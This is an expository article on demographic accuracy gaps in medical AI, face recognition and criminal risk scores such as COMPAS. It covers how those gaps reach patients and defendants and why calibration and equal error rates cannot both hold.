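Lotfinia and colleagues tested eight models on skin images and found no significant gap between skin types in AUROC, sensitivity or false positive rate. Their training data included two collections with a range of skin types, which may have helped prevent such gaps. The test data had 2,394 images of skin types I and II but only 689 of types V and VI, and an AUROC gap typically had to exceed 0.074 to reach significance, so a moderate disadvantage for patients with dark skin remains possible. Gaps between age groups were significant in all eight models for both sensitivity and false positive rate.

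General medical AI models can do very badly on dark skin. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) reports tests on the ten most common diseases in a public collection. MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med both scored lowest on skin type VI, the darkest, at 28.1% and 9.8% respectively. The developers of a competing model ran the tests. These scores alone do not show how much better each model did on other skin types.

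Doctors' error rates also vary between groups. Lotfinia and colleagues reanalysed a published study that included dermatologists as well as AI models. The dermatologists' AUROC did not differ significantly between patient groups in either of two comparisons, but all four comparisons of their sensitivity or false positive rate showed significant differences. People, like networks, may in effect apply the same threshold to groups whose images look different.

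### Tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope, and neural networks can learn to diagnose it from digital images of the slides. A patient's race or age is much less obvious in these images than in a photograph of skin, but accuracy can still differ between groups. In a study described in *Healthcare in Europe*, researchers tested four standard pathology models on slides of 20 types of cancer from many institutions. All four were less accurate for some groups defined by self-reported race, gender or age.

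Because four models agree, a flaw in one design is less likely to be responsible. The cause could still be a shortage of slides or differences between cancers, hospitals or the patients' stages of disease. Raumanns and colleagues also cite Vaidya and colleagues, who found racial bias in pathology models using large public cancer datasets. There is not yet an equivalent for slides of the chest X-ray experiments in which researchers changed only the mix of patients, so it is less certain how much scarce data contributes.

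## From a biased prediction to a patient's care

When a classifier misses more cases in one group, whether that group gets worse care depends on what happens after the prediction. Software turns the model's score into an alert or a suggestion, a clinician decides whether to act on it, and the patient may or may not get treatment. Each of these steps can narrow or widen the gap between groups.

### From score to treatment

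Suppose that every patient in a group needs a certain treatment. The share who get it is

share treated = s × a + (1 − s) × c

where s is the model's sensitivity and a is the share of flagged patients whom clinicians treat. Clinicians also spot some cases themselves, so c is the share of unflagged patients whom they treat anyway. If a and c are the same for groups A and B, the gap in treatment is

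(s_A − s_B) × (a − c)

The more clinicians rely on the model, the more its gap affects patients. If they ignored it completely, a and c would be equal and the gap would disappear, but the model would be useless.

In the invented example below, clinicians without a model treat 60% of the patients in each group who need treatment. The model flags 80% of these patients in group A and 60% in group B, and clinicians treat 95% of the patients it flags.

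| | Group A treated | Group B treated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Model; clinicians treat half of unflagged patients | 86% | 77% | 9 points |
| Model; clinicians treat a tenth of unflagged patients | 78% | 61% | 17 points |
| Model; clinicians treat no unflagged patients | 76% | 57% | 19 points |

When clinicians stay vigilant, both groups do much better with the model than without it, despite the new gap between them. The model leaves Group B worse off only if clinicians take the absence of an alert as proof that a patient is well.

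Limited capacity can also turn small differences in scores into differences in care. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, a study of how to fill in missing laboratory results, assumes that a hospital can give extra care only to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk. Some patients had fewer tests than others, and the method used to fill in the missing results affected which groups got priority.

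### Predicting deaths in intensive care

In *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction* (2022), Afrose, Song and colleagues from Danfeng Yao's group at Virginia Tech trained a neural network to predict which patients would die in hospital after at least 48 hours in intensive care. They used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from Boston. The network used 17 clinical measurements but not race or age.

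The patient died in 13.5% of the 14,681 training records, an imbalance ratio of about 6. White patients accounted for 70.6% of the records and Black patients for 9.6%. If Black patients died at the average rate, the network was trained on about 190 of their deaths.

The network's accuracy was 85% and its AUROC was 0.86. It correctly classified 88% of survivors but only 61% of patients who died. It identified 50% of deaths among Black patients and 51% among patients aged 90 or over. For patients under 30, the main problem was false alarms. Only 9% of those it predicted would die did so, compared with 40% overall.

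AUROC measures only how well the network ranks patients, although Afrose and colleagues call it misleading because the common class dominates it. A lower threshold would have caught more deaths but also caused more false alarms.

Group size only partly explains the results. Hispanic patients were also a small group, yet the network correctly predicted 83% of their deaths. In a second task, predicting five-year survival of breast cancer, results were similar for men and women, although men made up only 0.6% of the records. Some of the group figures are imprecise because certain groups had only about 200 records in the data used to choose thresholds, which would include about 27 deaths at the average death rate.

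### Copying the records of patients who died

To correct the gaps, Afrose and colleagues used what they call "double prioritized" resampling, which favours both a rare class and an under-represented group. For Black patients, they added up to 19 copies of the record of each one who had died, and trained a network on each version of the data. They shortlisted the three networks with the highest balanced accuracy and kept the one that best combined precision and sensitivity for deaths among Black patients. A hospital would use this network only for Black patients and train others for other groups.

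The method raised sensitivity by 6% to 38% of its original value in the four groups examined: Black patients, Asian patients, patients under 30 and patients aged 90 or over. In the oldest group, sensitivity rose from 51% to 66%. But in the breast cancer task, false alarms for patients under 30 increased so much that balanced accuracy fell.

The paper also reports a 163% gain for Black patients, but this is relative to the original network with a threshold tuned on Black patients alone. Together, the two comparisons imply that this threshold caught only 20% to 26% of deaths among Black patients, at most about half as many as the shared threshold did. Small groups may provide too little data to set a reliable separate threshold.

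It is also unclear how closely the copied records need to match the patient. In the breast cancer task, the network trained for a group correctly predicted the most deaths in that group in five of six cases. In the intensive-care task, this was true in only three of six. For Hispanic and Asian patients in that task, copying the records of Black patients who died worked better than copying those of patients who died in their own group.

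Giving the same records more weight instead of copying them had a similar effect. In the breast cancer task, it raised sensitivity for Asian patients from 62% to 80%. In their 2021 preprint, Afrose and colleagues had reported an increase to only 63% from a similar form of reweighting, so the benefit may depend on details of the procedure.

### Newer hospital models

More recent work on the same task suggests that a single measure isn't enough to judge whether such a correction has succeeded. In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman and Hashem (2026) compared several corrections for predicting intensive-care deaths in MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. Their own method balances combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance in the training data without regard to who died. Judgments of the same correction could differ substantially depending on whether they were based on accuracy and AUROC,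 sensitivity or the false positive rate. Results for one characteristic at a time also hid differences between combinations of characteristics. These differences appeared even in larger subgroups, so random variation in tiny samples is unlikely to be the only reason for them.

*An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) reports small racial gaps in a newer model, 0.011 in AUROC and 3.4 percentage points in the share of missed cases. That model predicts readmission, not death, so the result does not show that the earlier problem has gone away. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* describes a model trained on records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. It predicted death about equally well for men and women, but its performance varied with age and diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.87 for infections and 0.77 for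 tumours.

Other developers don't check how well their models work for different patient groups. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay*, published in January 2026, describes a model for patients with an irregular heartbeat. Black patients made up 7.4% of its training population and Asian patients 2.7%, and the researchers did not evaluate the model separately for either group.

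### Clinicians and biased suggestions

Experiments suggest that clinicians fail to catch many of a model's mistakes. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

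That study did not compare patient groups. But if a model is wrong more often for one group, clinicians who follow it will be too.

Jabbour and colleagues tested systematic bias in a randomised trial with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. Participants read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, according to The Hospitalist. About half of the participants also saw heatmaps that explained the AI's predictions by showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table combines figures from University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* and Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

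| AI model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

One biased model tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients, and its heatmap exposed the flaw by highlighting body fat. Yet clinicians who saw explanations from biased models still did much worse than clinicians with no AI. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which explanations also added little. AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it only to 88.5%, and this further gain was not statistically significant.

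The wording of a suggestion may matter more. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts whether to send medical help or the police to eight fictional mental health emergencies. They randomly varied the race and religion of the man in each description. An AI system biased against Black and Muslim men recommended an action, such as calling the police, to some participants and only flagged a risk of violence to others.

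Without AI advice, the clinicians showed no significant bias. With biased recommendations, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for White men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose description didn't mention religion. An odds ratio of 1.54 would raise a 30% chance of a police call to about 40%. The biased recommendations affected non-experts at least as strongly. Neither group showed a significant bias when the AI gave biased flags instead of recommendations.

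These results don't prove that flags are safe, because each version of the experiment had only about 80 to 100 clinicians, and the plausible range for the effect of flags on decisions about Black men (0.76 to 1.65) overlaps with the range for recommendations (1.06 to 2.25). Weaker advice passes on less of a model's bias but probably also less of its benefit, since flags from an unbiased system influenced clinicians less than its recommendations did.

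People who use a faulty system may not learn from experience to correct for its errors. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI's suggestions. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings can reduce the bias people pick up from an AI, although its experiments used fictitious diseases and tissue samples.

### A fair model and a wider gap

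A gap in diagnostic accuracy between patient groups can also grow when the model is equally accurate for all of them. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, tested 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors on photographs of 46 skin diseases. Without AI, the dermatologists included the right disease among their three guesses 38% of the time, and the primary-care doctors 19%. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, though the difference was not statistically significant for dermatologists.

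The doctors then saw a suggestion from a neural network that was right 47% of the time, with similar accuracy across skin tones. On the eight main diseases, the share of correct first choices rose from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary-care doctors. But the accuracy gap between light and dark skin widened by five percentage points for the primary-care doctors. Since their accuracy rose by nine points on average, it must have improved for both skin tones, but less for dark skin. The dermatologists' gap did not grow significantly.

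Groh and colleagues suggest that primary-care doctors know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin, so they may find it harder to judge the AI's suggestions. The order of the buttons on the screen also had a large effect. When the button for making the AI's suggestion the first choice came last instead of first, the share of correct first choices was 12 percentage points lower for dermatologists and 7 points lower for primary-care doctors.

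Care can be unequal even when the diagnosis is correct. Dermatologists in the experiment were less likely to order a biopsy for patients with dark skin when the condition was a potentially fatal skin lymphoma, but more likely to order one when it was eczema, which is common and comparatively harmless. A better classifier would not by itself change these decisions.

### Measured gaps and documented harm

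The studies based on MIMIC tested models on old records, so no patient's care depended on the predictions. The experiments with clinicians used photographs, past cases or invented patients. Together, these studies provide good evidence that models have accuracy gaps and that clinicians follow wrong advice, but harm to patients is an inference from these two findings.

The algorithm that used cost as a proxy for need provides more direct evidence, because a health system was using its scores. Afrose and colleagues cite the finding that Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same ranking. This shows unequal access to extra help, but not how many patients became sicker or died as a result. The cause was a flawed label, not a shortage of examples.

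Recalls and adverse-event reports could show injuries more directly. But to reveal a gap between groups, they would have to record each injured patient's group and how many patients in each group the system had assessed.

### When an unequal model still helps

Patient care is often biased even without a model. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) describes an audit of more than 5.3 million visits to 21 US emergency departments that used a standard five-level urgency scale. The departments gave 3.3% of patients too low a priority, and this happened about 19% more often to Black patients than to White ones. A model could have a similar gap and still improve care for both groups if it made fewer such mistakes overall.

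Rejecting every model with a gap could therefore leave the worse-served group worse off, as it would have in the skin experiment. But a gap is still unacceptable if developers could reduce it without harming anyone, even when the model improves on current care. A hospital should compare a model with the best practical alternative as well as with no model, and check that each group actually benefits.

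Measuring how a biased model affects patients requires data on their outcomes with and without the model, reported separately by group. Baydili and colleagues call for studies of clinical impact and for monitoring after deployment. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, recommends asking what decision a tool changes, what it is being compared with and who is harmed when it is wrong.

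A randomised trial would give the clearest answer, but for a small group it might have to be very large. Suppose a model reduced deaths in intensive care from 13.5% to 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this among Black patients at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 7,700 Black patients treated with the model and as many treated without it. If Black patients made up 9.6% of participants, as in MIMIC-III, the trial would have to enrol about 160,000 people. Researchers could enrol fewer people by measuring an outcome that the model changes more, such as the time until treatment, but they would then have to assume that faster treatment saves lives in every group.

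## Face recognition errors and wrongful arrests

Police use face recognition to identify suspects from photographs. The most dangerous error is a false match, which can make an innocent person a suspect. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States due to police reliance on the technology. Tests show that many face recognition programs produce more false matches for some groups than for others. It is harder to establish whether skewed training data caused any particular arrest.

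### From a photograph to a list of candidates

In a common training method, developers give a network photographs of many people and treat each person as a separate class, so the network learns features that tell them apart. Police will later search for people who were not in the training data, so the developers discard the last layer, which sorts faces into the training classes, and keep the features. These features are a list of numbers, often several hundred, called the face's vector. Two photographs should have vectors that point in almost the same direction if they show the same person, but not if they show different people. The software reports how close two vectors are as a similarity score.

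A police force stores the vectors of its reference photographs, such as mugshots, in a gallery. To search it, an officer submits a probe image, such as a frame from a security camera. The software converts the probe into a vector, compares it with those in the gallery and lists the closest faces. The officer can ask for a fixed number of candidates, or only for those whose similarity score exceeds a threshold. Without a threshold, the search returns candidates even when the suspect is not in the gallery, in which case every candidate is the wrong person.

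The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software from developers around the world. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes candidate lists with no minimum similarity score as suitable for police investigations, where people review the candidates. It also warns that a similarity score is not the probability of a match. Each developer chooses its own scale, so a score of 93 out of 100 does not mean that the software is right 93% of the time.

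### How few training faces could cause false matches

If the training data include few people from a group, the network has few examples from which to learn to tell members of that group apart. Its features may capture what their faces have in common better than how they differ. The vectors for different people in the group then lie close together, much as the rare classes in an imbalanced dataset can merge.

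A small amount of crowding can greatly increase false matches. Suppose the scores for pairs of strangers in a well-represented group follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. At a threshold of 0.4, about 3 in 100,000 pairs falsely match. If crowding raises the average to 0.1 in another group, about 135 in 100,000 do, 43 times as many.

According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a summary of its face recognition tests, false match rates differ when one group's scores are shifted relative to another's, and under-representation in the training data is one possible cause. NIST also finds that false matches occur mainly because two people look alike, even in photographs of excellent quality. Poor lighting tends instead to make the software miss true matches.

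### More faces, more false matches

A search compares the probe with everyone in the gallery, so a tiny error rate per comparison can become a large error rate per search. If m is the false match rate for one pair of strangers and N is the number of people in the gallery, a search for someone who is not in it produces at least one false match with probability

1 − (1 − m)^N

The table uses two false match rates. The lower one, 0.00003, is the overall rate NIST uses to set the threshold when it compares false matches between groups. The higher one, which an under-represented group might have, is ten times that.

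| People in the gallery | Chance of a false match if m = 0.00003 | Chance of a false match if m = 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 26% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 95% | Almost 100% |

British police search a database of more than 19 million custody photographs. At a false match rate of 3 in 100,000, each search would produce about 570 false matches. Keeping the chance of any false match in a search to 1% would require a rate of about one in 1.9 billion. Police therefore need a stricter match threshold for a larger database, but a stricter threshold also rejects more true matches.

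The formula assumes that every comparison is independent and has the same false match rate. In practice, a probe is most likely to falsely match someone of the same sex and similar age and origin, so the number of such people in the gallery matters more than the total number. NIST also points out that some programs do not search by making separate comparisons, so the formula does not apply to them.

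### From Gender Shades to the latest NIST tests

Concern about these gaps grew after *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but for no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Guessing gender is a different task from identifying a person, so these figures do not measure false matches. But the audit prompted NIST to examine differences between groups, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

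NIST reported in December 2019 that most of the face recognition algorithms it tested had different error rates for different demographic groups. When the software compared two photographs, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no large gap between Asian and white faces. This suggests that training data matter, although those algorithms could also have differed from the rest in other ways.

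NIST's more recent tests use a gallery of 349,746 people from four regions, with country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity. With one algorithm, searches for women who were not in the gallery produced a false match about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as often for West African women. With another algorithm, no group's false match rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

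Part of the difference comes from the makeup of the gallery. It has 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women, so an East Asian probe has more chances to match the wrong person. If false matches occur only within a group and increase in proportion to its size, group size accounts for a factor of about 3.4 for East Asian women and leaves a difference of about 60 times. For West African women, the same correction increases the difference from 19 to about 50 times. These are rough estimates because some people have more photographs in the gallery than others.

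The second algorithm shows that differences between people's faces do not make gaps of this size inevitable. But NIST does not control how developers train their software, so its tests cannot isolate the effect of the training data.

### Tests of the British police system

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the program that police use to search the Police National Database (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). The researchers photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 images. Almost all were real custody photographs, with about 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups.

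When a volunteer was in the gallery and the researchers set no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. Results were less even with a threshold. In the table, sensitivity is the share of searches for people in the gallery that returned the right person, and the false positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that returned anyone.

| Group | Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.9 | False positive rate at a threshold of 0.8 |
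|---|---|---|
| White | 91% | 0.04% |
| Asian | 98% | 4.0% |
| Black | 87% | 5.5% |

At a match threshold of 0.9, there were no false positives for any group. At 0.8, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. It was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those aged 42 to 76 (0.1%).

The gallery was balanced and the photographs were mostly good, so neither an excess of Black faces in the gallery nor blurred images can explain the gap. Black volunteers had the highest false positive rate at one threshold and the lowest sensitivity at the other, which suggests that the program is worse at telling Black people apart. If it had merely given them higher scores, their sensitivity would have risen along with their false positive rate, as happened for Asian volunteers. A stricter threshold for Black people would lower their sensitivity further.

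The exact ratios are uncertain. The volunteers included only 60 Black women, each photographed several times, so a few women who look like people in the gallery could account for many of the false matches. The rate for White volunteers, equivalent to one false match in 2,500 searches, is based on very few false matches, because the whole test included only 3,914 searches for people who were not in the gallery.

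The choice of threshold became controversial after Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The forces successfully lobbied to use a version known to be biased. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false positive, but about 8% of searches then missed a person who was in the gallery.

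The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only shortly before the results came out, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office, the UK interior ministry, replied that it had tested and bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. A small test could still have missed a real difference.

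### Three arrests

In July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, at gunpoint in Tennessee. Detectives in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating a woman who had used a fake army ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks, and face recognition software had suggested Lipps as a possible match. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before being transferred to North Dakota. She was released on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer produced bank records that placed her more than 1,200 miles away at the time of the crime. By then she had lost her home, her car and her dog (TechSpot, *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*, 2026).

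Lipps is suing the city and a detective for $10 million. Her complaint alleges that the detective knew she lived in Tennessee and did not fit the suspect's physical description. It also alleges that the match came from the photograph on the fake ID, not the surveillance video, and that the detective did not disclose this. If that photograph did not show the woman in the video, even a perfect algorithm could have led police to the wrong person.

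In August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake check at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026) reports that Detective Ryan Kilmer submitted an image from the bank's security camera to face recognition software, which returned an old booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of another man. Kilmer settled on Osorio, although according to the lawsuit, Osorio and the suspect had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank.

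On November 6, 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against Kilmer. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which cites Reuters. At this stage of the case, he also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which often shields US officials from such lawsuits. Meredith saw "good reason" to think that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

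The ruling lets the case continue but does not settle the facts, and Kilmer denies wrongdoing. As a trial court decision, it does not bind other courts, and it does not specify how much corroboration police need.

Corroboration was weak in the third case. Police arrested Robert Dillon in August 2024 for allegedly trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, more than 300 miles from his home. His lawsuit alleges that officers ran poor surveillance images through a face recognition program, which returned "a 93% match", according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology* (2026). A restaurant employee then picked Dillon's photograph out of a lineup.

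The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* calls the lineup in Dillon's case unreliable. The software had selected Dillon because he resembled the man in the images, so a witness could easily make the same mistake. Unlike a phone record or bank statement, the lineup was therefore not independent evidence. Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks.

### Did biased training cause the arrests?

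Earlier coverage often focused on Black plaintiffs. Fortune (2023), for example, described the arrest of Randal Quran Reid in Georgia for crimes in Louisiana, a state he says he had never visited. Together with the test results, such cases make it plausible that biased software contributes to wrongful arrests, but they cannot show how much.

A wrongful arrest usually requires the software to list the wrong person, an officer to choose that person, and everyone to miss the error before the arrest. Lipps's bank records and Osorio's whereabouts could have cleared them before they went to jail. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, links another arrest in the Jacksonville area to faulty use of the software and a lack of rigour in the investigation. In Nevada, a lawsuit described in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition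 by Reno police* alleges that untrained officers made thousands of unlawful arrests based on face matches.

Because of its size, a national or state database is also likely to contain somebody who closely resembles the suspect, whatever the suspect's group. If officers set no minimum similarity score, every search returns a list of candidates, regardless of the gaps in false positive rates between groups. Those gaps could still affect how high the wrong candidate scores, and an officer may trust a higher score more.

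Some of the people arrested also belong to groups with relatively low error rates. Lipps and Dillon were both about 50, and in the British test people aged 42 to 76 had the lowest false positive rate of any age group. The rate was also lower for men, such as Dillon, than for women. This comparison is only suggestive because American police often use other software, but it shows that people outside high-error groups can also be falsely matched.

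Comparing wrongful arrest rates by race requires the number of searches for each group as well as the number of wrongful arrests. Suppose police run 8,000 searches for suspects from group A and 2,000 for suspects from group B, and one search in 1,000 leads to a wrongful arrest in each group. Group A would have eight wrongful arrests and group B two, although the error rate is the same. Police forces rarely publish the necessary figures. A review by the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner gives 3,813 searches of the national database by Police Scotland in 2023–24 and 31,078 by London's Metropolitan Police, but these totals are not broken down by group.

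The known arrests are also an incomplete sample. The ACLU says that Maryland police concealed their use of face recognition from the court when they applied for a warrant in the case of a woman who spent six months in jail. If police do not disclose a search, defendants and researchers cannot easily trace an arrest back to it.

### The case for the technology, and the reply

Police agencies that run these systems tend to blame the officers who misuse them. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which oversees the program used in Dillon's case, told ABC News that the program's results "are never 'matches'" and that its training makes this clear. It said liability rests solely with any officer who arrests someone because of a search result. Dillon originally also sued the Pinellas office, but the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) no longer lists its sheriff as a defendant.

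Vendors emphasise how much the software has improved. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues that modern systems are highly accurate, that most errors come from variations in image quality, and that companies are less likely to sell the weakest algorithms NIST tests. Grother, who works on NIST's tests, confirms the improvement in a presentation with data up to 2026, reporting broad and lasting gains in accuracy.

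Grother also warns that users may keep old algorithms, as British police did. The program in the 2025 test dates from 2020, and its developer had since updated it several times. NIST and the National Physical Laboratory both found large gaps in false positives even with good photographs, so image quality does not fully explain the gaps.

The argument that officers are at fault is stronger, since a proper check would probably have prevented all three arrests. But requiring such checks does not ensure that officers do them. According to Osorio's complaint, the Florence police already had a policy that face recognition provides only leads and cannot establish a suspect's identity. Clinicians often follow wrong suggestions from a model, and police officers may do the same. If they do, a group with more false matches will face more wrongful arrests, even if officers are equally careless with everyone.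 New Jersey lawmakers are considering a bill to limit the use of face matches in applications for arrest warrants, which would give judges a chance to catch errors that officers miss.

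## Predicting reoffending and court outcomes

In bail, sentencing and parole decisions, judges consult risk scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. The best-known scores are simple formulas, not neural networks. Text classifiers predict a court's decision from a description of the case, or sort cases by subject. They are usually neural networks, but the ones described here are research models.

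### How COMPAS works

COMPAS is a commercial risk score from Northpointe, a company now called Equivant. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, summarise its documentation. A questionnaire supplies 137 items, which the program combines into subscales such as history of violence. It then multiplies each subscale by a weight, does the same for two ages, and adds the results. For violent reoffending, the formula is

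raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

COMPAS calculates a raw score in the same way as a single artificial neuron, and it has no hidden layers. It then converts the raw score into a number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with scores in a local population.

Northpointe keeps the weights secret, so outsiders cannot check an individual score. Rudin and colleagues reconstructed part of the formula from public records and found that it probably does not use age in the way the documentation describes. They also found people with long criminal records and low scores, but could not tell whether those scores were errors.

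### The 2016 dispute

In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation which concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the journalists obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them were arrested for a new offence within two years. They treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

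| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Sensitivity | 72% | 52% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

In Broward County's records, Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher-risk score from COMPAS. Black defendants were also the largest group in these records, so a shortage of them there cannot explain the gap. The data that Northpointe used to develop COMPAS are not public.

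Northpointe replied that precision was similar for both groups, so a higher-risk score meant much the same for a Black defendant as for a white one. It also objected that counting medium scores as positive inflated the false positive rate. But when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk.

ProPublica answered with likelihood ratios, which divide sensitivity by the false positive rate. The ratio is the factor by which a higher score multiplies the odds of reoffending. It was 1.6 for Black defendants, raising their odds from 1.06 to 1.70, and 2.2 for white defendants, raising theirs from 0.65 to 1.45. A higher score was therefore more informative about white defendants. ProPublica took the ratios to mean that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants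 with higher scores, but according to its own precision figures, the Black defendants were rearrested slightly more often.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports an error in how ProPublica assembled its data. The error raised the overall reoffending rate in the dataset from 36.2% to 45.1% and distorted precision, but barely affected the false positive rate or sensitivity.

Analysts also disagree about whether race itself affects the COMPAS score. ProPublica calculated that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending. Rudin and colleagues object that ProPublica handled age incorrectly. After subtracting their own estimate of the effect of age, they found that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race. They add that a model using only age would be as "unfair" as COMPAS by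 ProPublica's definition.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reach the opposite conclusion, using methods meant to separate causes from correlations. They find that race does raise the scores and that regression models like COMPAS widen the racial gap already in the data. However, they describe the Broward records as COMPAS's training data, although ProPublica compiled them from scores that COMPAS had already produced. The study therefore can't show how much bias COMPAS added to the data Northpointe actually used. Outsiders cannot settle the question because the formula and many of the questionnaire answers are secret.

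### Why both sides could be right

Northpointe argued that a given score meant a similar chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants, while ProPublica objected that the tool's error rates differed between the two groups. Both can be true when the base rate, the share of people who reoffend, differs between groups.

Suppose a tool gives everyone in groups A and B either a high or a low score. In both groups, 60% of people with a high score reoffend and 20% of people with a low score do, so the tool is equally well calibrated for both. The base rate of reoffending is 40% in group A and 30% in group B.

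| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| High score, reoffend | 300 | 150 |
| High score, do not reoffend | 200 | 100 |
| Low score, reoffend | 100 | 150 |
| Low score, do not reoffend | 400 | 600 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 14% |

To give group B the same error rates as group A, the tool would have to give high scores to 225 people in group B who reoffend and about 233 who do not. A high score would then mean a 49% risk in group B but a 60% risk in group A, so the tool would no longer be equally calibrated.

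Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that this conflict follows from a formula that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × sensitivity

Here p is the base rate. If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, they cannot also have both the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate.

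Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores with any number of levels. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who reoffend, and equal average scores across groups for people who do not. A score can meet all three only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or prediction is perfect. The proof also applies to risk scores that people assign.

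These proofs show that a gap must exist, but not that it must be large. If a high score in the example meant a 90% risk and a low score meant 10%, the false positive rates would be about 6% and 4%. COMPAS, by contrast, classified only 65% of the Broward defendants correctly. Better information about defendants could therefore narrow the gap in error rates without sacrificing calibration.

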